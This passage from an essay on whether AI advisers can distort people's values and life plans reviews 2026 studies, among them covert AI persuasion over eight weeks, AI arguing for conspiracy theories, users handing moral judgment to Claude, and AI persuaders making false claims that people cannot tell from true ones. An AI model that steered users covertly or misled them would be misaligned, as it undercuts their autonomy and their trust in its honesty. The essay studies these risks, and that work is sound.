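These experiments put people in a situation the researchers chose. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group looked instead at what people do unprompted. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them themselves.

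The researchers count a value judgment as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences. For example, someone who cares about a forest might talk to an AI about a plan to clear it and, without noticing any pressure, come to think that economic needs should come first. Because transcripts seldom reveal someone's deep values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which for value judgments means that a user hands moral questions over to the AI.

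In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, meaning that the user systematically left moral judgment to the AI. About 1 in 210 had moderate potential, meaning that the AI regularly decided what was right or wrong for the user. Across all three kinds of distortion (of beliefs, value judgments and actions), about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases. Most users in the value-judgment cases asked questions like "am I wrong?" and accepted the answers, rather than resisting pressure.

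People who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up to risky ones more often than to the average one. They did so less often than average when the conversation contained signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar in four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. People who talked with an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards, and rated it as more informative, than people whose AI argued against one. So Ines's satisfaction with her adviser is poor evidence that it is treating her well.

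*Who's in Charge?* reports about 50 conversations in which users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached. Its summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me", which illustrates how users disowned what they had done but is not a user's exact words. In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a user had visibly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

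We can conclude little from that absence, as the researchers acknowledge. They saw single conversations, so they could detect regret only if a user expressed it before the chat ended. Their test also resembles Christman's, since it looks for people who feel alienated from what they did or decided. Someone who never finds out what happened will never feel that way, so even a complete record of (d) would contain no complaint from Ines.

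The classifications are rough too. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The definition works best for people who already have a settled value to depart from. It is of little help with Ines in (a), who has no plan and is trying to work out what she cares about.

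### Arguing openly and steering in secret

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing the slow steering in (c). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

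On this evidence, the adviser in (a) is much more likely to succeed than the one in (c). If that holds for life plans, it's good news, because the method that gives Ines something to assess is also more likely to work. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a similar line between persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny.

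But the adviser in (c) probably has some advantages over the chatbot in the experiment. The chatbot had to wait until someone mentioned the policy, while Ines's adviser can bring up herons every day. The chatbot also had to argue against a view that people already held, while Ines has no plan to defend. And her adviser has two years instead of eight weeks. If each eight weeks added another point, two years would add 13, though nobody knows whether such effects add up.

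*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. The AI failed to make them more confident, even when it argued for what they already believed. If the same is true of plans, the adviser would probably steer more effectively by dwelling on the drawbacks of teaching than by praising the marsh.

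The effects of open persuasion also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they made far more factual claims per conversation, about 37 against 12 when the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, AI raised far more money for a children's charity than the canvassers did, but after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

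So a single conversation, however good, probably won't give anyone a lasting aim. An adviser that Ines talks to most days could renew its effect each time, and the researchers think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. They also found that people could hardly tell a persuader's true claims from its false ones, so Ines may weigh every reason the adviser gives her and still choose the marsh because of things that aren't true.

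*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) examines whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people know its purpose, using 60 British policy issues. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label made little difference. By Colburn's standard, part of the chatbot's influence was covert, because it depended on people not knowing its purpose. But some people may have discounted good arguments just because they disliked being persuaded, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that they judged the arguments more fairly.

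There is little sign so far that AI systems are changing minds on a large scale outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if they were as persuasive in daily life as in studies, we should already see the results. But Tadepalli looks for those results in elections and campaigns, and a few hundred people who took up a new purpose on a chatbot's advice would be much harder to notice.

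### What nobody has measured

No experiment has followed people for years after they took up a life project that an AI system proposed. Chi's and Schimpf's participants had goals for a few weeks, the secret arguments lasted eight weeks, and the longest follow-up, at ten months, concerned opinions about policy. A marsh takes decades, and most of what would make it Ines's own, such as learning its birds, quarrelling with the farmer and staying through a bad winter, happens after the first two weeks. In Chi's study, people with AI-written goals felt about as little ownership after two weeks (4.23) as at the start (4.19). That may be because the goals would never have suited them, or because two weeks is too short to grow into a goal.

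Researchers also haven't given people the same large aim by different routes and compared how they held it, as the marsh variants do on paper. Variant (d) is impossible, and nobody should run (b) or (c) on people who haven't agreed to it. But researchers could run an honest version with people who have just retired and want a project. An adviser could offer half of them a single suggestion and the other half several, with reasons for and against each. Five years later, the researchers could ask participants why they were still pursuing their projects, then offer them an attractive alternative and see who was able to consider it seriously.
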